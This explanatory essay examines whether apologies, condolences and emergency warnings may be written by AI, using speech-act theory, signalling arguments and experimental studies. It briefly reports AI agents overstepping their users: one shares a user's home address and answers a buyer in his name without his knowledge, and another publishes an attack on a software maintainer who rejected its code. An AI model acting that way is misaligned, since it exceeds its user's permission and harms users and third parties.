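# Which messages people should write themselves: AI authorship of apologies, condolences and emergency warnings

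## What AI authorship is, and what sensitive messages do

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, extends or writes a message for the sender. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defined the term this way nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared, when the everyday examples were autocorrect and Gmail's suggested replies. People now ask chatbots to write whole messages, including some that matter a great deal to the recipients, such as apologies to friends, condolence letters and flood alerts. A few of these messages have caused public anger when the AI's role became known, including a condolence email that a Vanderbilt University office sent its students after a shooting in 2023. This has led to a dispute over which messages people should write themselves.

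The definition excludes talking to a chatbot or a voice assistant such as Siri, since neither speaks on behalf of another person. It also excludes the algorithms that rank a news feed. Personal messages fit the definition easily, but public ones fit only loosely, because Hancock and colleagues had communication between individuals in mind and a county's flood alert goes from an office to thousands of strangers. Even so, someone speaks for the office. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) extends the term to schools for this reason, since a teacher who writes to parents speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment in the message. With institutions, it helps to distinguish the sender, whose message it is, from the signer, the person or office whose name appears under it. The recipient is the person addressed.

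### From spelling correction to an unprompted reply

Suppose Pavel promised to drive his neighbour Ruth home from hospital and forgot. He types, "Im sorry I forgot you on Thursday. You waited two hours and thats my fault." An AI system could contribute anything from a trivial part of this apology to all of it.

| AI involvement | What Pavel supplies | What reaches Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | His two sentences | The same sentences with the apostrophes put in |
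| Translation | Two sentences in Czech | An English version, in words he may not know |
| Rewording | His two sentences and a request to improve them | "I'm so sorry I forgot to pick you up on Thursday. You waited two whole hours, and that is entirely my fault." |
| Drafting from points | "Forgot Thursday, two hours, my fault, will drive her next week" | A paragraph built round those points |
| Writing from a bare request | "Write an apology to my neighbour, I forgot to pick her up" | A paragraph that guesses why he forgot, how he feels and what he will do about it |
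| An agent acting unprompted | Standing access to his messages | A reply to her complaint, possibly before he has read the complaint |

A message is AI-assisted if the sender wrote part of it or set its content, and the AI edited, translated or extended it. This includes a message that the AI drafted from the sender's list of points. A message is AI-written if the AI produced the whole text from a bare request. The difference is one of degree, because each detail the sender adds to a request makes it more like a list of points.

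Rewording deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the example, the facts stay the same, but "so", "whole" and "entirely" make the message express more regret than Pavel did. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) treats emotional intensity, politeness and distress as graded signals and examines what a reader can still infer about the sender's state after a language model has polished the text. Spelling correction doesn't raise this concern. Hancock and colleagues note that people widely accept AI that makes a message clearer, such as autocorrect and machine translation, and that readers kept blaming writers for spelling mistakes even after spellcheckers arrived. They were much less certain that people would accept AI that improves how the sender comes across.

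When the request is bare, the AI also supplies facts and commitments. If the paragraph includes "I have set a reminder so that this never happens again", Ruth gets a factual claim and a promise, but Pavel may have done nothing to back up either.

Hancock and colleagues call the extent of the AI's changes its *magnitude*, and the degree to which it works without the sender's supervision its *autonomy*. The rows of the table down to the bare request differ mostly in magnitude, since Pavel can still read the text and decide whether to send it. An agent removes that final check. Chatbots answer when someone asks them something. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that agents run the same kind of language model in a loop, so they can take steps while the user is not looking. It describes the case of Matt Robb of Toronto, who in September 2026 let Meta's agent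 Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

### Apologies, condolences and warnings as acts

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the mid-twentieth century that many sentences that look like statements do something else. For example, saying "I promise to meet you tomorrow" makes a promise. Philosophers call such acts speech acts. *Speech Acts*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, counts something as a speech act if a person can perform it by meaning, in what they say, that they are performing it. Promising, resigning, apologising and warning meet this test, but convincing doesn't, because a person can't convince someone just by saying that they are doing so.

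Austin distinguished two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the act does not happen at all. A bystander who declares a liner to be the *Noam Chomsky* has not named it, because he has no authority to do so. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of its own standard, as when someone promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming. That person has still made a promise and has to answer for it, even though it was insincere. A speech act's sincerity condition is the state of mind that it expresses and that its speaker ought to have, such as belief for an assertion, intention for a promise, or regret for an apology.

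So if Pavel sends the AI's paragraph and means it as his apology, he has apologised, on Austin's account. If he feels no regret, the fault is the same as in a handwritten note he didn't mean. The sincerity condition doesn't depend on who composed the words, and couples marry using words written centuries ago. An AI agent that sends the apology while Pavel is asleep is a harder case. *Speech Acts* describes a sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" and has promised nothing. The agent's apology seems similar, although Ruth cannot tell that Pavel was asleep when it was sent.

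In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle tried to improve on Austin's classification of speech acts, technically called illocutionary acts. Apologies and condolences both belong to the class he called expressives, whose point is to express a state of mind, though people use them for different purposes.

An apology admits a wrong and expresses regret for it. The admission can have consequences for the sender, since the recipient may hold them to it. It also has to fit the facts: an apology for being late fails if the sender never came, however well it reads. A condolence is meant to show that someone shares the loss or at least attends to it, so particulars matter, such as the dead person's name or something the sender remembers about them. It admits no wrong and usually tells the recipient nothing new. An institution's condolence is harder to classify. A university does not grieve, though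 people who work there may, but it can pay attention to its students.

Warnings fall into two of Searle's classes, because a flood alert both asserts that something bad is coming and directs people to act. It also has a sincerity condition, which is that the duty officer believes in the danger. But the officer's feelings don't matter to households on the flood plain, who need the right road, the right shelter and enough time. Strictly, the officer has warned them once the alert goes out and they understand it. Getting them to leave is a further effect, like convincing them, but it is the reason for having alerts. A sincere alert that sends cars over a flooded bridge is worse than none, and an accurate alert from an office with no power to order an evacuation may still misfire as an order.

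### How common AI help is

Large American surveys measure which tasks people use AI for, but seldom who receives the result. In July 2025, AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* found that 34 percent of adults, and about half of those under 30, had ever used AI to write emails. Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* reports a survey of 1,144 adults six months later, in which 44 percent had used AI to revise something they had written and 40 percent to write a paragraph or more. For each task, 15 percent did so at least weekly. The question combined work, school and personal interest, so the results don't distinguish quarterly reports from love letters.

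Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 49 percent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February use chatbots. Its list of purposes includes medical advice and companionship but not writing to other people. Among users, 72 percent said chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with others, 13 percent said they help and 15 percent said they hurt. Chavda's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026.

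Data on personal messages is more limited. TechRadar's *AI is even writing our Christmas cards now* reports a November 2026 survey of 2,000 British adults, in which about one in eight had used AI for sentimental messages in their Christmas cards. The same month, ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story by Albert Stumm, described a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai has set up in several American cities for people's AI secrets. One slip read "I had AI write my breakup text." Another person confessed to using AI for a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's eightieth birthday. The slips show what sort of message people feel they have to own up to, though not how common such messages are. Danielle Hass, a consumer researcher whom Stumm interviewed, found in her experiments that people felt equally guilty about using AI for personal messages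 whether or not they had used AI before. Tai and another researcher in the story made exceptions for couples without a shared native language and for people with dyslexia.

A small interview study, *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), suggests that people use AI more for formal messages than for messages to friends. Its twelve students sorted their academic correspondence of the past six months by recipient and channel. They reported using AI for 62 of 80 groupings that involved teachers or other staff, and for 6 of 30 that involved fellow students. They explained that email to an instructor had to be right the first time, while they could write to friends freely. But they also used AI to explain missed deadlines, and those formal messages are often apologies. According to *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people also feel tempted to give AI the emotional work they find hardest, including apologies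 and condolences, because it produces very empathetic text.

About two in five American adults have had AI write a passage for them. The share who have used it to write to someone they love is probably much smaller, and the British figure for Christmas cards gives only a rough idea of its size.

### How the experiments work

Much of the evidence on how recipients react comes from vignette experiments, in which participants judge an imagined situation and researchers randomly vary one detail between groups. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with help from a friend, John, and then hearing it harshly criticised at a community meeting. John sent a short message taking the blame. Some participants saw only the message, while others also saw the line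 "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". In a parallel version, John had organised the event and blamed the participant. All participants then judged how likely a warm person, or a cold one, would be to write like that.

The study randomly assigned who saw the label, so the two groups should not differ systematically in age, temper or opinion of AI. Both groups read the same text, and ChatGPT had written every message, including those without a label. Any difference in how the groups responded is therefore the effect of the label. If the label lowers the recipient's opinion of the message or its sender, that drop is called a disclosure penalty. A design like this cannot show whether John would have written something better or worse himself. To test that, researchers have to keep the label constant and vary the text.

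Studies often report the size of such a difference as *d*, the gap between two group averages in units of the spread of individual answers:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If readers rate John's warmth at 5.6 out of 7 without the label and 5.0 with it, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, then *d* is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and we draw one reader at random from each group. The reader who saw no label gives the higher rating about 56 percent of the time when *d* is 0.2, 64 percent when it is 0.5 and 71 percent when it is 0.8. Even with a large effect, then, the reader who saw the label gives the higher rating about 29 percent of the time.

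A small difference can also go undetected in a small study and be reported as "no difference". Khadpe and colleagues recruited 130 people, and kept 119, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect, equivalent to a *d* of 0.5 between two equal groups. An experiment of that size would usually miss a true effect of 0.2.

A bigger worry is that nobody in these experiments received a real message. John is imaginary, no real friendship is at stake, and a label under the message discloses the AI use, which most real senders would not mention. Researchers accept this because invented scenarios let them control exactly what differs between groups. Interviews are less controlled and give a rather different picture. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a few participants called other people's use of AI in their relationships insincere or a shortcut, but most took it as a sign of effort.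 One who had discovered that her mother was asking AI how to talk to her said it felt so warm that she almost wanted to cry. However, these participants all used AI for such advice themselves, some were only guessing how they would feel, and the mother had asked for guidance rather than having a chatbot write her messages. The interviews therefore don't overturn the experiments, but they do suggest that people can interpret the same AI use differently when it comes from their own mother rather than an imaginary friend.

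### Three views

On the authenticity view, the sender of an apology or a condolence must find the words, because finding them is part of the regret or attention that the message expresses. On the accountability view, anyone or anything may draft a message as long as some person can explain it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. On the results view, the right author is whichever one serves the recipient best, for example by comforting a mourner or giving correct instructions to a household in a flood's path.

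## The case that the sender must find the words

By Austin's test, Pavel has apologised to Ruth once he sends the AI's paragraph and means it. Someone who holds the authenticity view can accept this and still think that he owes her more. There are three arguments for this, which people often treat as one because all three count against the common case of a sender who types a bare request and pastes in the result. The constitutive argument is that composing an apology is part of recognising the wrong. The signalling argument is that effort makes words credible, and AI removes the effort. The respect argument is that the sender owes the recipient attention. The three arguments lead to different conclusions when the AI's role stays secret.

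### Composing as part of the apology

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith described an ideal, the "categorical apology", as a benchmark for judging real apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) lists its twelve features. The person apologising sets out the facts in detail, accepts the blame, admits each harm without using a small one to hide a large one, and names the moral principle they broke. They also commit to reform and feel an appropriate emotion, such as guilt or sorrow.

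Several of Smith's criteria require work that a person skips by simply asking an AI for an apology, although writing the text oneself isn't one of them. Pavel has to go back over Thursday and see that, besides missing an appointment, he left a woman who had just come out of hospital waiting for two hours with no idea whether anyone was coming. If the AI supplies that thought, the apology can include it without Pavel ever having had it. Smith may not agree with this use of his criteria. In a curriculum vitae from May, Smith (2026) lists an article called "Can AI Apologize for Me?" as in progress.

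The sociologist Tavuchis (1991), in *Mea Culpa*, gives a different reason to look past the text. He observed that an apology, however sincere, cannot undo the deed, and yet "in a mysterious way" it does. Marrus (2006), in *Official Apologies and the Quest for Historical Justice*, relays this observation through the legal scholar Martha Minow. Pavel's apology doesn't erase Ruth's two hours at the hospital. Presumably it changes Pavel, who now condemns what he did. According to an essay in Public Seminar, an apology is as much for the offender as for the victim, since it lets the offender reclaim a moral character. If that is even half right, a paragraph that leaves Pavel unchanged misses much of the purpose of apologizing.

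Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, applies the argument directly to chatbots. In his example, Jamie pastes messages from a quarrel with a partner, Kia, into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them on. The replies express what Jamie intends better than Jamie could have, and they persuade Kia. Battisti thinks Jamie has still done wrong, and he rejects three easy explanations. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Kia might mind even if Jamie told her. Lack of effort can't be the reason, because some people apologise well with ease and nobody blames them. Jamie doesn't necessarily lack commitment either, since Jamie may have turned to ChatGPT out of worry about getting it wrong.

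Battisti's own explanation distinguishes two kinds of duty between partners. If a man agrees to mow the lawn and pays a gardener to do it, he has kept his word. If his partner's sister dies and he pays a psychologist to console her, he has failed her, even if the psychologist does it better, because she wanted comfort from him. Battisti calls duties like consoling her *authenticity-based*, and he counts apologising among them. To fulfil one, a person must go through the thinking and feeling that produce the act, and the act must fit the character that the partner has come to know. Training ChatGPT on all of Jamie's old messages wouldn't help, because even if the result sounded exactly like Jamie, Jamie would still not have worked out what to say.

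This seems right about content but much less convincing about phrasing. Suppose Pavel lies awake on Thursday night, realizes what he did, and in the morning gives the AI four points to turn into a paragraph. He has already done most of what is on Smith's list. Arranging the clauses doesn't seem to be part of the regret as well, unless Pavel only finds out what he thinks by writing it down. Plenty of people are like that, which gives them a reason to attempt a draft before asking for help. Battisti himself accepts translation and grammar checks, and acknowledges using ChatGPT to check his own paper for typos. He also sees nothing wrong with using a chatbot to explore one's feelings before the conversation.

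### Effort as evidence

The signalling argument comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence explained why people might take degrees they would never use. A degree can show an employer that its holder is able, provided that less able people would find earning one too hard to be worth the trouble. A signal of this kind is believable because faking it would take more effort than the reward justifies.

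*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) builds on Spence to explain what AI does to apologies. Anyone can claim to be sorry. When people have a motive to lie, and neither reputation nor punishment keeps them honest, a bare claim is weak evidence, even when it is true. So people do things that would be hard to explain unless the claim were true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call such an act a *mental proof*, an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind. It can work in two ways, and a good apology uses both.

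One is cost. Suppose a careful letter costs its writer *c* in time and discomfort. A sender who values the friendship would gain $b_{\text{high}}$ from being forgiven, while one who only wants to avoid awkwardness on the stairs would gain $b_{\text{low}}$. Each of them writes only if the gain exceeds the cost, so the letter tells them apart when

$$b_{\text{low}} < c < b_{\text{high}}$$

Suppose a sender who values the friendship gains 10 from sending a letter, one who doesn't gains 2, and writing it takes 5 units of effort. Only the sender who values the friendship will write, so Ruth can infer from a letter that its sender does. If a chatbot cuts the effort to 0.1, both will send one and she learns nothing from receiving it. If a tool only halved the effort, to 2.5, writing would still take more than the indifferent sender gains, so a letter would still tell the two apart. Wojtowicz and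 DeDeo make the same point about partial savings, which may explain why light help with spelling did a sender no harm in an experiment they cite.

An apology can also show that the offender understands what they did. Cryptographers study how a person can prove that they know something without reciting it, usually by doing what only someone with that knowledge could do. An honest person should pass such a test every time, and a bluffer almost never. An apology works a little like this. To describe the incident in detail, recognise the harm and say which norm they broke, the offender needs a good mental model of the other person, and having one is some evidence that they will behave better next time. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think an apology needs to show both this knowledge and effort, so a heartfelt letter about the wrong offence fails, as does an accurate one that looks effortless.

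According to the signalling argument, an apology that takes no effort to write is not evidence of remorse, even if using AI to write it is no offence. After two University of Illinois professors caught dozens of students cheating in a data science course, Futurism reported, they received nearly a hundred emails of apology, most of which appeared to come from a chatbot. They projected the emails on a screen in class, with the repeated phrase "sincerely apologize" highlighted. In February 2026, a judge in Christchurch, New Zealand, considering an arsonist's letters of remorse, asked two AI tools to write a letter expressing remorse to a judge, and recognised from the results that hers were computer-generated. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology* reports that he didn't criticise her for using AI, but said that a computer-generated letter "does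 not really take me anywhere". He took 5 percent off her sentence for remorse, where her lawyer had asked for 10.

Any other good evidence would therefore do. Pavel can drive Ruth to her next appointment, or knock on her door and answer her questions. Cryptographers have found that proof is easier when the sceptic can ask questions, because a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. The argument gives Pavel a reason to do something that an indifferent person wouldn't bother with, but not a duty to find the words. It is strongest where trust is low, so it matters more to a judge than to a neighbour of twenty years. Effort was also never a perfect guide, because a fluent writer could always write a moving letter in five minutes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo concede that signalling can be wasteful, as Spence had pointed out, and that people may sometimes be better off when AI ends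 it.

### Attention owed to the recipient

Wojtowicz and DeDeo also give an example that fits their theory less well. Someone rings a crisis hotline, feels heard, and then suspects that the volunteer has been feeding the conversation into a language model. The caller concludes, "I am truly alone." The caller wanted a person to listen, and perhaps nobody did. Although this can be read as a loss of evidence, the caller doesn't seem to be estimating the volunteer's character.

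The respect argument generalises from cases like this. Battisti mentions the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral obligations are relations between persons, each with the authority to hold the other to account. On that view, Ruth has a claim on Pavel, and he meets it by giving her his attention. What Ashktorab and colleagues call a *rote apology* comes closest to a pure violation. Their category includes the recording that apologises to callers on hold and the human operator who reads "sorry for the delay" off a script. Such an apology is harmless when the wrong is trivial but can be an insult when the wrong is serious. A student quoted in The Daily Beast's *Vanderbilt Apologizes for ChatGPT-Written Email About Michigan State Shooting* (2023) made a similar complaint about the condolence email, seeing a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community.

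People can give a message attention without writing it themselves, though. If Pavel spends an evening talking through what happened on Thursday with a chatbot and sends the message that results, he has given Ruth more thought than if he had scribbled "sorry, completely forgot" in ten seconds. So the respect argument allows for some AI-written messages and counts against many human-written ones.

### When nobody finds out

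Suppose Pavel sends the AI's paragraph after a bare request. Ruth is moved, forgives him, and never learns how he wrote it.

Under the constitutive argument, the apology is still incomplete because Pavel never did the recognising. Battisti calls his standard *second-person* authenticity because the partner assesses it. Ruth would judge the message to be Pavel's, but Battisti says that a partner can get this wrong, so his answer must be that she is mistaken.

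The signalling argument gives a less clear result. The letter convinced Ruth that Pavel cares about her. If he doesn't much care, he has deceived her. If he does, her belief is true but rests on bad evidence, and it isn't obvious that she has lost anything. The harm comes later and falls mainly on other people. For now, readers seem not to allow for AI use at all. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), recipients who were told nothing about how a message was written thought as well of its sender as recipients who knew that a person had written every word. Once readers start to suspect AI, they will also doubt letters that people did write themselves. Wojtowicz and DeDeo worry about a student in a poor country, with no recognised qualifications, whose thoughtful email to a professor might once have led to an opportunity. That student would lose the chance because other people secretly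 use AI.

According to the respect argument, Pavel failed to give Ruth something he owed her. Hiding the AI's role is a second wrong, since she may thank him for care he didn't take. But if he had thought about her all evening before asking the AI for wording, he would be hiding much less, because she would be right to believe he had given her his attention, even if she was wrong about where the sentences came from.

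### Cards, speeches, poems and prayers

People have sent each other borrowed words for centuries, and any argument that condemns all of them is probably flawed. The sociologist Radu, in *When Is Emotion "Real"?*, compares AI condolences with sympathy cards. An AI message to a mourner seems cold, yet people happily sign mass-produced verses by strangers. She suggests that a card still feels connected to human emotion because a human wrote it. That difference seems small. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT isn't an author because it can't promise or assert anything and has no beliefs or intentions. But the person who wrote the card's verse never knew the man who died and isn't offering condolences to anyone. In both cases, only the person who signs the message can offer them.

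Radu's other explanation, that a card has a meaning everyone shares, is better. The widow can see which words were printed, and she gives the sender credit for choosing the card, signing it and remembering to post it. Many people buy blank cards so that they can add a memory of their own. An AI message has no such shared meaning yet, and an ordinary email doesn't show which part is the sender's. How much a card can do also depends on who sends it. In Battisti's account, the duties between partners depend on what they can reasonably expect of each other, and something similar must hold in other relationships. A card may be all that a colleague owes, but a husband who hands his bereaved wife a card and does nothing more has not consoled her.

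Using a speechwriter is acceptable for the same reason. Listeners know that presidents employ speechwriters, and they want the president to commit publicly to the words. Private ghostwriting is different. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with the mind behind Christian's letters, which is Cyrano's. Even if Christian feels everything in them, she is choosing him for qualities that belong to Cyrano, which is very close to Battisti's worry about Kia. Reading a poem at a funeral raises no such problem, because the reader names the poet and the mourners understand that the reader's contribution was finding the poem, which can take more thought about the dead person than writing a paragraph would.

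Set prayers are the hardest test for the constitutive argument, because nobody thinks a prayer insincere just because the congregation didn't compose it. The Catholic Church prescribes many of its prayers word for word, yet Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, invited priests on 19 February to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". This was advice rather than a rule, and he gave several reasons. One was that the brain, like a muscle, wastes away without use, which applies equally to other writing, such as a parish newsletter. His other reasons are closer to the authenticity view. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* (2026) quotes him as saying that "to give a true homily is to share faith", which AI will never be able to do. CP24's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to avoid AI for sermon writing*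 (2026) quotes him as saying that people also want to see the priest's own faith and experience. At about the same time, thetimes.gr (2026) reports, the Vatican announced an AI system to translate liturgical texts into as many as 60 languages. This is consistent with his advice, because the liturgical texts a priest recites belong to the whole Church, while the congregation takes him to be speaking for himself in a homily.

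### Whether adopting words is enough

If a mourner can make a poem their own, perhaps Jamie can do the same with a chatbot's draft. Lavazza (2025) argues in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us* that using AI reflectively, as a kind of co-author, can support authenticity. In his version of the case, Jamie refines the request and changes the wording until the message is right, and may find words that Jamie had lacked. Following Kant, Lavazza adds that there is something admirable in a person who finds apologising hard and gets help in order to do their duty.

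In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) replies that nobody has a duty to apologise beyond their abilities, so Jamie owes Kia only the clumsier apology that Jamie can manage alone. This should reassure anyone who turns to a chatbot because their own draft looks inadequate. His main objection to co-writing is that Kia can't tell which parts of the message are Jamie's. But that objection is about evidence, so it belongs with the signalling argument. If Jamie worked out over six drafts what had hurt Kia, Jamie recognised the wrong, whether or not Kia can verify it.

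The main danger in co-writing is that agreeing with a good sentence is much easier than thinking of it. Jamie may read "I made you feel like an afterthought", find it apt, and understand no more than before, perhaps without noticing. Kia can find out by asking Jamie to explain the sentence without the chatbot's help. Battisti allows for something like this when he says that Kia could put off her judgement and see whether Jamie has learned anything.

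Adoption can be sincere, but sincerity doesn't settle what the recipient may assume. A 2023 Prindle Institute essay on the Vanderbilt email points out that nothing in it was insincere or badly worded, and concludes that the lack of a human author was not the main concern. The email also disclosed its source, in a line crediting ChatGPT. Readers can learn from a label where the words came from, but they need a convention to know what the gesture is worth, and they need to know that before the message arrives. Greeting cards took generations to acquire such a meaning. AI messages may acquire one too, as Radu expects, and most of the signalling objection would then no longer apply, because nobody would take a polished paragraph as proof of effort. The constitutive objection would still apply to senders who had never worked out what they were apologising for.

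This argument applies to people who matter to each other. Battisti thinks few would object to a postal clerk using AI to serve customers better, because that relationship is mostly instrumental. He leaves open how much authenticity patients can ask of their doctors. A flood alert is more like the clerk's service than a message between spouses, though households will want someone to call if it sends them down the wrong road.

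## The case that a person must answer for the message

The accountability view holds that an apology or an order needs a person who has the standing to give it, has adopted the text and is answerable for it. Standing is the position or authority that an act requires. For example, only the person who did a wrong, or someone entitled to speak for them, can apologise for it. Adopting the text means knowing what it says and making it one's own. Being answerable means being able to explain the text, correct it and take the consequences.

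Academic publishing has nearly made this a rule. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for submitted work. The journal editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) asked whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it and could answer for every claim, rather than judging AI help only by the amount of generated text.

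### Four acts and who can perform them

Suppose a water company lets a filter fail and hundreds of its customers fall ill. Its advertising agency can express sadness, but it can't apologise for the company unless the company authorises it to. A director can, and the director's apology commits the company to an account of what went wrong and, usually, to putting it right. But if an AI wrote "we failed to replace a worn filter" and nobody at the company read it, the customers have an admission that nobody there has checked or decided to act on. Managers may then want to blame the software, but courts may not let them. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court rejected a medical practice's defence that the chatbot on its website was a third party.

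An evacuation order depends on public authority. Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a legitimate order obliges people to act without giving them a reason. Households therefore rely on an official with the legal power to decide, such as a mayor in some places. That official vouches for the judgment that leaving is safer than staying, and may later have to defend it to people who left their homes. If nobody in the office knew what the order said, nobody made that judgment, and nobody can tell a caller whether her street is included or notice that the order needs withdrawing. In Austin's terms the order has probably misfired, but the households can't tell and will leave anyway.

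An office could approve its AI's messages in advance. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss an example from the philosophers Green and Michel, in which a police department implicitly endorses whatever traffic fines its AI system issues. That might be tolerable for fines, because a driver can contest a wrong one and get the money back, but a family that drives into floodwater because of a wrong warning can't undo the harm by contesting it later.

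A witness has standing to make a sworn statement because of what she knows. A lawyer can draft it, but only she can swear to what she saw, and she risks prosecution if she lies. Suppose she tells an AI that the car was "going quite fast", the AI writes "well over the speed limit", and she signs the statement without reading it. The court then has a claim based on nothing anyone saw, and she can't defend it under questioning. Even if she had read the claim and adopted it, her agreement wouldn't turn something she never saw into testimony.

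Families expect to hear of a death from someone like a doctor or a police officer, whose role assures them that somebody has confirmed who died. That messenger is also responsible for answering their questions, such as whether the person who died was in pain and where the body is now. If a hospital's system wrote and sent the message without anyone reading it, the news might still be true, but nobody would have made sure that it went to the right family, and nobody would be expecting their call. The accountability view seems incomplete here, because a carefully checked letter with a doctor's direct number would satisfy it, but many families would want a person in the room.

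In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, says the person behind the agent later came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that this operator apologised and claimed to have neither commissioned nor read the post. Shambaugh has an apology from someone he can't name, for a text that apparently no person decided to publish. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* suggests that accountability may belong at the level of system design. That might prevent another attack, but it doesn't give Shambaugh anyone who can explain or defend the accusations in this one.

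### Whether an AI could be the one who answers

An AI system has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, which may be enough practical reason to require a person to answer for the message. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can assert, promise or apologise at all.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that only something that others can sanction can make assertions. On Williams and Bayne's account of the argument, listeners must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and developers use human feedback to adjust them. However, Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, and without interests, nothing can be bad for them. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button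 for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses, but the presses do not punish it.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that chatbots can't give their word because doing so requires cooperative speech. A cooperative speaker shows the listener respect by trying to get things right for them, and the listener owes respect in return. People owe chatbots no such respect, he argues, so chatbots can't be cooperating in this sense. Someone who thinks that chatbots do cooperate could reply that people do owe them respect. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that the outputs have no literal meaning because the systems lack the necessary intentions. Even this would not be much of a problem for Pavel, because he could supply the intention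 when he adopts the paragraph.

On the other side, Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the gate number in the same way from both. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suggest that philosophers could find a less human-centred notion of assertion to fit machines. Williams and Bayne take a middle position and conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", rather like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Chatbots defend, explain and retract what they have said, much as people do. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside language models that track whether a statement is true, and shifting these patterns made models treat false statements as true.

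The accountability view could be right however most of this debate is settled. Even if the airport's computer does assert that the flight leaves from gate 12, a passenger who misses it will still complain to the airport. A toddler can make true statements, but nobody would let her sign an evacuation order. The view depends on the narrower claim that an AI can't bear the consequences of being wrong.

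Löhr thinks this leaves a gap. He imagines a household assistant that is still learning its owner's habits. It agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. The manufacturer finds no defect and has no control over what the assistant learns, so it seems wrong to blame the manufacturer, yet someone has broken their word. Löhr would rather extend responsibility to the assistant than say that it never agreed to anything. This may fairly describe how the owner feels, but it doesn't compensate her for the failure. The gap is easier to avoid when an AI drafts a message for someone, since that person can read it before it goes out.

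Promises have become a harder case because AI agents can now keep some of them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls a promise empty when the agent has no means of keeping it, such as the ability to schedule future actions or remember things between sessions. An agent with a working calendar can keep a promise to send a reminder, but it may still not recognize whom it owes the reminder to. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to.

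Apologies are harder still. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) accept for the sake of argument that people can usefully treat a chatbot's statements as if they were testimony. A stargazer can find her way by Orion's belt without believing in the hunter, because the pretence directs her to real stars. But a user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns nothing about the world beyond the chatbot. Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the chatbot made a mistake. A further argument, that many chatbots forget a conversation once it closes, has lost force as agents gain lasting memories. Magnus and colleagues add that the same sentences could be a sincere apology if they came from a person in the right circumstances. The accountability view depends on this point, because it holds that the words are usable and the problem is that no person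 answers for them.

### Chatbots that apologise for their own errors

These three philosophers also worked with IBM researchers on *Who's Sorry Now*, a preregistered experiment on how people judge chatbots' apologies. Ashktorab and colleagues recruited 195 people online and analysed the answers of 162, after excluding a pilot group and people who failed attention checks or gave poor responses. Participants read about a fictional user, Alice, whose chatbot gave her stereotyped career advice, cited an article that didn't exist and got the time of a booking wrong.

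The researchers wrote three apologies for each mistake, all with the same correction. The rote version contained only "I'm sorry" and the correction. The explanatory version added the cause of the error, and the empathic version added the harm the error might do. Participants saw nine pairs of apologies and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

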